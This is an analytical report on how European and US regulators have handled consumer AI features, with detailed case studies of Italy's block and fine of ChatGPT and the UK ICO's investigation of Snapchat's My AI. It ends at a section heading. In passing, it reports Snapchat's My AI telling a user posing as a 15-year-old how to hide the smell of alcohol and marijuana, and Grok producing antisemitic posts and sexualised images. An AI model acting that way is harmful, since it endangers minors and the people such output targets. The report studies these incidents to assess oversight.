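# Enforcement actions against AI features as tests of regulatory capacity

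## What the regulators can demand, and how to measure their capacity

Since 2023, regulators in Europe and the United States have investigated generative features, which are functions in consumer products that use an AI model to produce text, images or other content. Their targets include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI chatbot, Meta AI, the companion-chatbot service Character.AI, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that is available inside the social network X. Three kinds of authority have conducted most of these investigations. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law in each EU country and the UK. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, enforce consumer protection law.

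These offices have authority over a chatbot when it processes personal data, runs on a large platform, or is marketed with promises that may mislead consumers, although no legislature created them to supervise AI.

### Why consumer features count as evidence

The cases also interest people who worry mainly about frontier systems, meaning the most capable AI models of their time and the agents that developers build on them. Most regulators have not yet had to act on a frontier system. California's 2026 case against OpenAI, over a break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, comes closest. Some legislatures have since passed laws specifically for frontier developers, but the older laws have a longer record, mostly involving chatbots and image generators.

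*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) makes a similar argument about platforms. Child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal content, so a Commission that cannot enforce the law against it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The argument also applies to frontier systems, but a regulator's failure with a consumer chatbot is much stronger evidence than its success. Anyone can test a chatbot and publish the result, and the regulator often learns of a problem from the newspapers. A frontier system may cause harm inside the developer's own network before release, where outsiders cannot see it. If a regulator takes years to deal with a visible problem, there is fair reason to doubt that it could handle a hidden one. Acting within weeks is weaker evidence that it could, because it may not have had to discover anything the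 public did not already know.

Even the stronger half of the inference has weak points. A regulator may shelve a complaint about a chatbot because it considers it a low priority, and move faster when more is at stake. A poor result may also come from the statute, because a privacy authority can only ask privacy questions. Political pressure seems less likely to ease as the stakes rise. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is already pressing Europe to scale back DSA enforcement, and it would probably press at least as hard over American companies' most valuable models.

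Regulatory capacity here means a regulator's ability to notice a problem, obtain the facts, understand them, and impose a remedy that holds. Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022), in *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, studied how ready British regulators were for AI and whether they wanted to pool knowledge and resources. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) set three tests for a whole national regime: coverage, capability and urgency. The four-part definition used here is narrower, but an outsider can check most of it against a case file. Staff and budgets contribute to capacity, but a well-staffed office can still fail to obtain a document from a company.

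### The Commission under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, such as X, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. Under Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, such a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service and "related systems" at least once a year, and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. The law's examples include redesigning a feature and marking realistic generated images.

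The Commission can apply those two articles to generative features. When it opened its Grok investigation in January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) cited both the general duty to assess and mitigate risk and the duty to report on Grok before deployment. A weakness of this approach is that the company writes the first account of its own risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. However, a bad assessment can itself be an offence. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in 2026, partly because, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, Temu had not properly examined how its own recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

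The Commission can gather information before it opens formal proceedings, and it usually begins with a request under Article 67, made either as a "simple request" or by formal decision. A company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a simple request risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover, but it can't be fined for failing to reply. If the request is made by formal decision, the Commission can also fine a company up to 1% for failing to reply, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it does. Both kinds of request can also go to other businesses that may have relevant information, which matters when one company runs the platform and another builds the model.

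The Commission needs consent to interview people, but it can order an inspection by decision without the company's consent. Its officials may then enter premises, copy records, question staff and demand explanations of algorithms. If the company resists, the member state must help, with force where national law allows. A national judge may check that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Under Article 72 the Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms, make the company preserve documents, and bring in outside experts. On paper, these powers are enough for the Commission's engineers to examine the model behind a chatbot.

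The Commission has three main ways to change the company's conduct. During an investigation, it can order temporary interim measures if initial evidence points to a breach and users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It can accept commitments from the company and make them binding. Or it can decide that the company has broken the law, after sending it preliminary findings, a provisional statement of the breach, and giving it at least 14 days to respond. That decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, or about 22 days of revenue. The same maximum applies if the company fails to comply with interim measures or binding commitments.

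*Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025) counted more than 70 requests for information and 14 proceedings by the Commission as of November 2025. Two of the proceedings had ended, both in commitments, and no company had yet been fined. The Commission issued its first fine on 5 December 2025, €120 million against X over its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and its obstacles to researchers. It later fined two marketplaces, first Temu and then AliExpress. The AliExpress fine, in July 2026, was €550 million (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*). None of the three fines concerned a generative feature.

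Interim measures are rarer still, and Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) describes them as historically underused. In June 2026 the Commission used one to order Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. That order rested on competition law, so it shows the Commission's willingness to act early but provides little evidence about enforcement under the DSA.

### Data protection authorities under the GDPR

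Lawmakers gave the Commission sole charge of the DSA's systemic risk rules partly because of their experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), where, Jóźwiak writes, enforcement had suffered from fragmentation and inertia. The GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities. It covers personal data, so it applies to a generative feature through the model's training data, what users type, and what the feature produces about real people. A company must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk use of personal data. Authorities often ask for the DPIA first because it shows what the company considered before launch.

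Data protection authorities have broad powers, which are blunter than the Commission's. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority order a company to provide any information it needs, carry out audits, and obtain access to data, equipment and premises. It can then warn or reprimand the company, order changes or erasure, or ban processing temporarily or permanently. For a chatbot, a processing ban comes close to a shutdown, at least within one country. Ignoring an order can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

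Which authority can use these powers depends on whether and where the company is established in the EU. In a cross-border case, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment becomes the lead supervisory authority, and it is the only one the company has to deal with. The others can comment on and object to its draft decision. For many large American technology companies, the lead is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A local authority can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, but it must tell the lead, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it on its own territory.

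Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may, in exceptional circumstances, bypass the lead authority and impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. To make them last, it must ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent opinion or a binding decision. The UK has its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and its regulator answers to no lead authority. It can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

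### State attorneys general

Every American state, and the District of Columbia, has a consumer protection law that authorises its attorney general to sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, though the reach and remedies of these laws differ from state to state. The laws don't need to mention AI for an attorney general to argue that a company deceived parents about how safe its chatbot was for children, or that releasing it in that state was unfair.

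Before suing, an attorney general can send an investigative subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is a legal order to hand over documents or answers. Private litigants mostly lack this power. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8*, a provision of the state's trade law, lets the recipient ask a court to change the demand or set it aside. A Nebraska statute reproduced by CounselStack allows at most 20 days to do so. If the company does not answer, the attorney general has to go to court. Tennessee's attorney general did this in March 2023, asking a judge to order compliance in several states' joint investigation of the video app TikTok. According to Kelley Drye's *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands*, a company that holds out may face a fine or contempt of court, depending on the state.

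Judges usually apply a lenient test when deciding whether to enforce these requests. In another Tennessee case, summarised by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the court enforced the state's requests because they were relevant to the investigation, described clearly enough what the state wanted, and put no undue burden on the company. But a state's consumer law can exempt the conduct under investigation. NAAG's *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement* includes a Michigan appeal ruling that the attorney general could not subpoena the drug maker Eli Lilly over insulin prices, because the Food and Drug Administration regulated the company's conduct and the state's consumer law exempts conduct that a regulator has authorised. If a federal agency ever licensed chatbots, their makers could try the same defence in a state with a similar exemption.

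Attorneys general also write letters, including cease-and-desist letters demanding that a company stop conduct they consider illegal. The company isn't bound to comply until a court agrees. Letters are cheap and quick, and dozens of attorneys general can sign the same one, so letters make up much of the visible activity. Most cases that go further end in a settlement, often one that a court can enforce, and a few go to trial.

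### Asking, ordering and obtaining

A regulator can ask for information through a simple request under the DSA or what Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025) calls a voluntary access letter from an attorney general. It can also order the information through a formal decision, an order under Article 58 or a civil investigative demand. It obtains the information only when the documents, data or access arrive and are complete enough to use. Only obtaining it shows capacity to establish the facts, but press releases mostly announce requests and orders.

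Outsiders often cannot tell what information companies have given regulators. Fabbri (2025), in *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms*, tried to trace how a request to X on 12 October 2023 led to formal proceedings on 18 December. The Commission had published neither the request nor X's reply, so Fabbri had to compare a press release with the decision that opened the case. In its preliminary findings in July 2024, the Commission said it had relied on internal company documents and interviews with experts, but it published neither. In November 2024 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's use of a general presumption of confidentiality to refuse to release X's 2023 risk assessment.

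Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since companies have business secrets and investigators do not want to reveal their strategy. As a result, the evidence on whether regulators got the information they demanded comes from court fights over subpoenas, fines for false answers, and final decisions that quote internal documents. A case that closes without any of these leaves almost no evidence, and the lack of evidence does not show that the company cooperated fully or that it refused.

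### Five dates

Timing is easier to observe, provided that everyone starts the clock at the same point. Five dates make the cases comparable:

- Harm made public: the day on which journalists, researchers, users or the company itself first brought the problem to public notice.
- First formal step: the first official act on record, such as an opened investigation, a formal request for information or a subpoena.
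- First binding step: the first act that the company must legally obey, whether an order or a commitment that has become enforceable.
- Final decision: the act that closes the regulator's case, including a settlement or a decision to drop it.
- Outcome after appeal: what remains once the courts have finished.

A subpoena can count as both the first formal step and the first binding step, since the company has to answer it or challenge it. It changes nothing for users, so it helps to record separately when an order first applied to the feature itself. Many cases have no final decision or no appeal, and it is better to leave those entries blank than to guess.

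The starting point matters a lot. Suppose newspapers report on 1 March that a chatbot invents criminal convictions for real people, and regulators in two countries take up the case.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm made public | 1 March | 1 March |
| First formal step | 1 June | 8 March |
| First binding step | 1 July | 7 June |
| Days from first formal step to first binding step | 30 | 91 |
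| Days from public harm to first binding step | 122 | 98 |

Regulator A looks three times as fast as regulator B when time is counted from the first formal step, but regulator B's order came 24 days sooner for the people whose convictions were invented. Measuring from the opening of a case makes a regulator look faster if it opens the case late. That is a good reason to measure from the public harm and record the formal step separately.

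Real cases are messier because there can be more than one formal step. The Commission announced its formal Grok investigation on 26 January 2026. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7* quotes the Commission as saying that it had already sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly about antisemitic posts from mid-2025. Taking the request as the first formal step adds 129 days to the length of the case. It also puts that step before most of the public outcry over sexualised images, so the Commission looks slow on the antisemitic posts but early on the images.

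It is also hard to decide when a case ends. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing proceedings. The X case that opened in December 2023 produced its first fine just under two years later, and Pingen (2026) notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the part about illegal content and information manipulation was still running. X then asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a DSA fine, so the case has a final decision but will have no outcome after appeal until they rule.

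### Whether the remedy held

A fine shows that a regulator won its case, but not whether anything changed for users. Chapman doubts that fines alone will bring change, since technology companies have paid penalties for a decade without changing fundamentally. Alphabet's revenue is about $1.3 billion a day, so a fine as large as AliExpress's would equal roughly half a day's revenue.

More useful signs of a regulator's capacity are whether the company changed the feature, whether anyone outside the company checked the change, and whether the problem came back. When the Commission finds certain breaches of the DSA, it must require an action plan that includes an independent audit, and it can charge daily penalties if the company does not carry out the plan. The commitments it accepted from AliExpress in June 2025 go further and set up a monitoring trustee, an outside overseer like those used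 in financial regulation. Elsewhere, checking depends more on the regulator continuing to follow up, or on users complaining again.

This takes time even when the company cooperates. The Commission gave X 90 working days from the December 2025 decision to submit a plan for its advertising archive and researcher access. It accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, more than seven months after the fine, and X still had to carry out the plan after that.

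## Italy's data protection authority and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, ten days after a bug at OpenAI made the news. The chatbot returned within a month with new privacy notices, opt-out forms and an age gate. The Garante then took 19 months to fine OpenAI €15 million, and in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine because the authority had lost the right to decide the case. The block and the fine involved the same authority, company and facts, so the difference in outcome is mostly due to procedure.

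### The block

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March its president used a power for urgent cases to temporarily bar OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. In practice, OpenAI had to withdraw the service there.

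The bug triggered the order, but the authority also had four wider concerns, which it listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine. OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the many other people whose data it had collected. It had none of the six legal grounds the GDPR accepts, such as consent or a contract, for training its models on personal data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, although the law requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it set a minimum age of 13.

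Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, and so no lead supervisory authority. OpenAI had acted as if the Irish regulator already had that role. On 23 March, one day before setting up its Irish subsidiary, it reported the bug to the Irish regulator and assumed that the other authorities would be told. The Garante later fined OpenAI for not reporting the bug to it directly, since 440 of the people potentially affected were in Italy.

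### Nine conditions

The Garante sent OpenAI its first written questions on 4 April, after the block had begun. The company offered commitments, and on 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data, for users and non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training |
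| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Opened a form for people in Europe |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
| Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Added links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
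| Stop using the contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| Let users opt out of training on their chats | 30 April | Provided a form |
| Ask every user's age and shut out minors | 30 April | Refused accounts to under-13s, and let in those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| Propose real age verification by 31 May and introduce it by 30 September | 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti |
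| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran an interview, two newspaper notices and a web page, without agreement |

Legitimate interest is the GDPR ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions due that month. The Garante announced ChatGPT's return the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The block had lasted 29 days.

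The conditions were also fairly easy to meet. OpenAI needed web pages, forms and a date-of-birth field, but it did not have to retrain a model or remove anyone's data from the material it had already trained on. The condition on correcting falsehoods came closest to the model itself, but the Garante let ChatGPT return while OpenAI was still looking for a method, and with a weaker age gate than the Garante had asked for.

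The two later conditions, age verification and an information campaign, went less smoothly. OpenAI named Yoti as its age-verification provider on 29 September, one day before the deadline. Yoti could estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or check an identity document. OpenAI adopted the system only for users in Italy. The Garante expressed "strong opposition" to the information campaign because OpenAI had not agreed it with the regulator first, and in June it found the company's revised plans below expectations.

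### What the Garante found out

The Garante also sent OpenAI two formal requests for information, on 4 April and 6 October 2023, which the company answered on 19 May and 20 November. OpenAI said that more than 99% of the text in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It also said that it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works.

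The most useful evidence OpenAI gave the Garante was the date on the first draft of its impact assessment (DPIA), 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority also had to ask specifically for OpenAI's analysis of its legitimate interest, which arrived undated. After a hearing in April 2024, the company confirmed that the first draft of this analysis was from 24 February as well. The Garante could therefore show from OpenAI's own documents that the company had not recorded a legal basis before it released the product.

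The authority relied more on OpenAI's own account for technical matters. It asked whether the company used particular techniques to detect personal data in text and how it processed such data during training, and OpenAI referred it to an earlier answer about safeguards in general. At the hearing, OpenAI answered questions from the Garante's officials about how it had trained GPT-3 and how outside testers had probed GPT-4 before release, but these answers were still the company's own descriptions. This reliance did little harm because the case was about notices, dates and age checks, but it would matter much more in a case about what a model can do.

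### The fine

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December. The €15 million came to 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to show a legal basis before launch, for inadequate information and for the missing age checks
- €5.68 million for the information campaign
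- €320,000 for not reporting the bug to the Garante

More than a third of the fine concerned a publicity campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers, with content it would approve first. OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine within 60 days. The Star's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024) reported that OpenAI instead called the decision "unreasonable" and announced an appeal.

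The Garante's finding on training was narrow. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it chose a legal basis before launch. It did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on data collected from the web, the question that matters most to other developers. It treated that as a continuing matter for the Irish regulator, which had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024. It also sent the Irish regulator the complaint about false statements.

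Some people thought the fine was too high. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) compares it with the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. But the article calls the underlying breaches difficult to contest.

### Why the Rome court annulled it

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Rome's court of first instance annulled the decision in full (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority.

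The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule reserves cross-border cases for the lead authority, and ChatGPT affected people in several countries. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante's case was still open, and the GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an EU establishment during a case.

The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board to fill the gap. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and only a final decision settles which authority is competent. The opinion is not binding law, but the judge considered it an authoritative guide. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have handed over the file in February. It issued its decision almost nine months later.

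The Garante replied that the opinion covered only breaches that were still going on, which it had already sent to Ireland. The breaches over missing notices and age checks had ended by the end of March 2023, when the block took effect. The Garante cited a paragraph stating that the questions in the opinion concern "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge also saw a practical problem, since a court would have to examine the substance of each breach before it could tell which authority was allowed to do so. Other national authorities with files on OpenAI had already passed theirs to Ireland.

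PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported that the full reasons for the ruling became available on 28 May 2026. A week later, Christakis and Monga (2026) argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave no authority in charge. A lead authority gets its powers from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. By contrast, the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that Ireland will take up the allegations.

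I find the critics' worry the more convincing of the two on the finished breaches, because the court never explained how Ireland would acquire power over them. The Garante also made Ireland's task harder when it insisted, in order to keep the case, that these breaches had ended. OpenAI could now quote that finding to the Irish regulator. The worry applies less to the allegations about accuracy and about the legal basis for current training, since everyone agrees that those belong to Ireland.

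The ruling gives companies under investigation in several countries a clear incentive to open a European office, because they can have all the investigations moved if the office is recognised before any regulator reaches a decision. It doesn't prove that OpenAI set out to escape the Italian regulator. OpenAI set up its Irish company six days before the block, and says it was already working on this before the bug.

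| | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|
| Harm made public | 20 March 2023 |
| First formal step | 30 March 2023, emergency order |
| First binding step | 30 March 2023, the same order |
| Final decision | 2 November 2024, announced 20 December |
| Outcome after appeal | Annulled on 18 March 2026 |

The ten days between the first two dates make the Garante look slightly faster than it was. Anyone could have noticed the missing age check on launch day, 120 days before the block.

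After the block, the Garante had 322 days to finish before Ireland took over. It sent its charges on day 302. OpenAI caused part of the delay by taking more than six weeks to answer each set of questions. But 140 days passed between the company's first answers and the Garante's follow-up request, while the two sides were also arguing about the campaign and age verification. A decision by early February 2024 would have survived the objection that defeated the fine.

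### Authorities that did not block

Several other authorities took up ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, including those of Spain, Poland, France and some German states. In April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force published only "preliminary views" in May 2024, as the investigations were continuing. Cross-Border Data Forum found that none of these other authorities had published a final decision about the launch period by March 2026. Much of the reason is probably that OpenAI's files had moved to Ireland.

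These countries are an imperfect comparison because they benefited from Italy's block. OpenAI opened its objection form to people across Europe, so users in Madrid, for example, got part of what the Italian authority had demanded. Nobody can say what the slower inquiries would have achieved without the block.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, five days after the Italian order, in response to a complaint that the company had collected and used personal information without consent. Under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the commissioner can investigate and recommend changes, but only a court can order them. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the investigation on 25 May, almost four weeks after the revised ChatGPT became available in Italy.

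### Was the block disproportionate?

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate within days. The Garante's own file offers some support for this view. The Garante cut off a service with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy before asking OpenAI any questions. It later rated OpenAI's failure to report the bug a minor breach, because the bug affected few people and OpenAI had fixed it quickly. OpenAI said it had received no complaints or requests from users to exercise their rights in the months before the order. The Garante could instead have ordered changes by a deadline while the service kept running.

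OpenAI had also begun to improve its privacy practices before the order. It started work on its legitimate-interest analysis in January 2023, published an online opt-out form for users in February and revised its privacy policy in mid-March. The Cross-Border Data Forum's conclusion that OpenAI would have made none of the changes voluntarily is therefore too strong.

Some changes came only after the Garante stepped in. OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out before the Garante intervened, and it introduced the age gate to get the service back. It also told the authority that the measures had become part of how the company works. OpenAI may have said this in the hope of a smaller fine, but it would have had little reason to admit the gap for non-users if it were not true.

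The best evidence that the block worked is the timing of OpenAI's compliance. Two days before the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions for its return to the market. Of the two conditions due after its return, it left one to the last day and never properly met the other. This was partly because the later conditions were harder, but one of them was a newspaper campaign with an agreed text, which a company that by then had a worldwide audience could have managed.

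I think the age gate and the rights that millions of non-users had lacked justified the 29-day block of ChatGPT. The Garante's case is weaker because it did not ask its questions first. A week's notice would have done little harm and made the order much easier to defend.

### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

On 2 February 2023, before it blocked ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It fined Luka €5 million on 10 April 2025, more than two years later, and opened a new investigation into how the company trains its model. Luka has challenged the decision in court, according to Garante Privacy's press release on the fine, *AI* (2025).

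In late January 2025, before restricting the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the answer wholly insufficient and restricted the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January. The restriction was still in place in March 2026, when Cross-Border Data Forum described the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT because it wanted to return to Italy, but DeepSeek's owners did not engage, so the restriction kept the service out without improving it. Later in 2025 the Garante also imposed a provisional restriction on a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people, according to Garante Privacy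 (2026).

The Garante imposed no such block on Character.AI, which several US states have also pursued. The Garante's inquiry began on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority investigation into Character Technologies*, and ended on 3 July 2026 with orders to correct the service and a fine of €158,000, about 1% of OpenAI's. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026) lists the articles breached, which include the duties to inform people, to write a DPIA and to appoint a representative in the EU. That last duty applies only to companies with no EU establishment, so the Garante again acted without a lead authority.

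The Rome court's reason for overturning the ChatGPT fine does not apply to the fines against Luka and Character.AI, provided neither company had a recognised EU establishment on the day the Garante decided. The cases against DeepSeek are more vulnerable. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, and Christakis and Monga note that if it opened a recognised office in one EU country before any of them finished, every pending case would fall.

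## The UK regulator and Snapchat's My AI, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), threatened to stop My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, from using British users' data. The ICO kept control of the case because, since Brexit, a company cannot move a British privacy case to Ireland by opening an office there. Snap, the American company that owns Snapchat, rewrote its risk assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without an order or a fine.

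The dispute was about the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that Snap had written before launch. The ICO doubted that it met the legal standard.

### How the ICO got the assessment

Snap released My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, on 27 February 2023 to Snapchat+ subscribers, who pay for early access to new features. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap passes each message to OpenAI together with some of the user's earlier messages, the user's city or region if Snapchat has access to it, whether the user is under 18, and Snap's own instructions on how to reply. If a message suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to include in the answer.

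Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the seven weeks when only subscribers could use it, before Snap opened it to everyone on 19 April, although they make up only about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK. In March The Washington Post reported tests in which My AI told a user posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) recounts the episode from a later lawsuit.

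Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the two sides met on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO later asked informally for the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" and offered to answer some general questions first. On 19 May the ICO sent an information notice, which legally required Snap to provide every version of the DPIA.

| Version of the DPIA | Date in 2023 | What else happened |
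|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February | Snap released My AI to subscribers three days later |
| Second | 13 April | Snap released it to everyone six days later |
| Third | 19 May | The ICO sent its notice the same day |
| Fourth | 26 May | Snap sent this version to the ICO the same day |
| Fifth | 22 November | The ICO had threatened an order 47 days earlier |

Snap had at least finished a DPIA before launch, if only by three days, which OpenAI had not done for ChatGPT.

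Snap sent the three earlier versions on 31 May with parts blacked out, saying that it had removed links to confidential internal documents and that the missing parts were not "material" to the inquiry. The ICO insisted on unredacted copies and had them for all four versions by 5 June, 17 days after its notice. Snap later told the ICO that those internal documents held its detailed privacy and risk assessments for My AI, which the ICO would have missed if it had accepted the redacted copies.

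On 23 June the ICO opened a formal investigation and demanded many of the linked documents in a second notice. The material it collected included Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's replies from April to June. The ICO cited the log as evidence that the chatbot was processing information about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

The ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October, four months after it had all four versions. The notice was not binding. The ICO proposed to bar Snap from using British users' data for My AI until Snap had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. In *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law. Information Commissioner John Edwards nonetheless spoke of a "worrying failure", according to Saker-Clark's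 *UK data watchdog issues Snapchat enforcement notice over AI chatbot* (2023).

### What the assessment had to contain

Article 35 of the UK GDPR lists four things a DPIA must contain. The ICO provisionally found that early versions of Snap's DPIA fell short on all four, and Snap answered each criticism in the fifth version.

| Legal requirement | What the ICO found missing | What Snap added |
|---|---|---|
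| Describe the processing | How Snap used chats for advertising, how long it kept them, how much sensitive data it handled | Each step of the data's path to OpenAI and Microsoft, retention periods, user numbers |
| Assess whether it is necessary and proportionate | How a generative chatbot changes what people reveal, compared with a search box | A comparison with older search services |
| Assess the risks to people | Advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale, teenagers' understanding of what happens to their data | Seven risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate review for ages 13 to 17 |
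| Set out measures against the risks | Measures specific to teenagers, an explanation of Snap's security policies | Age-based instructions to the model, a view for parents, limits on homework help, details of security |

On generative AI, the ICO objected that Snap had treated My AI much like its existing search function. It referred Snap to a Financial Times article on unreliable AI answers and to a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about criminal uses of language models. In the fifth version of its data protection impact assessment, Snap acknowledged the technology's "relative novelty" and considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, concluding that they would probably be more cautious. Elsewhere in the assessment, Snap listed the risk that teenagers would overshare with My AI or rely on it for emotional support, and end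 up isolated. The two passages are hard to reconcile, at least for teenagers, but the ICO made no finding on whether Snap's conclusion was right.

The argument over teenagers was sharper because it rested on Snap's own risk ratings. In a DPIA, a company rates the likelihood and severity of a harm, combines them into an overall risk, and then rates the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the company to consult the ICO before it starts processing the data. In each of its first four DPIAs, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant", and the overall risk as "high". It also rated the risk after safeguards as "high", and marked it as "accepted". Snap had not consulted the ICO, which seemed to be a second breach.

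Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that Snap had rated the remaining risk to children as medium at meetings on 22 to 24 February, and that nobody had noticed the wrong entry as the team updated the document. The ICO accepted the explanation, but pointed out that Snap had repeated an important error four times despite calling its process "careful, thorough and rigorous".

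The ICO was generous to accept the executive's statement. Its decision cited no minutes or other record of the February meetings, and a table that a company fills in before any dispute is usually better evidence than a statement it signs afterwards. The ICO may have had little choice, since only the table contradicted the executive. It could have asked for the meeting records, but the decision mentions no such request. If companies can take back an awkward entry this easily, the document will be much less useful to regulators.

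### What the ICO decided, and what it left open

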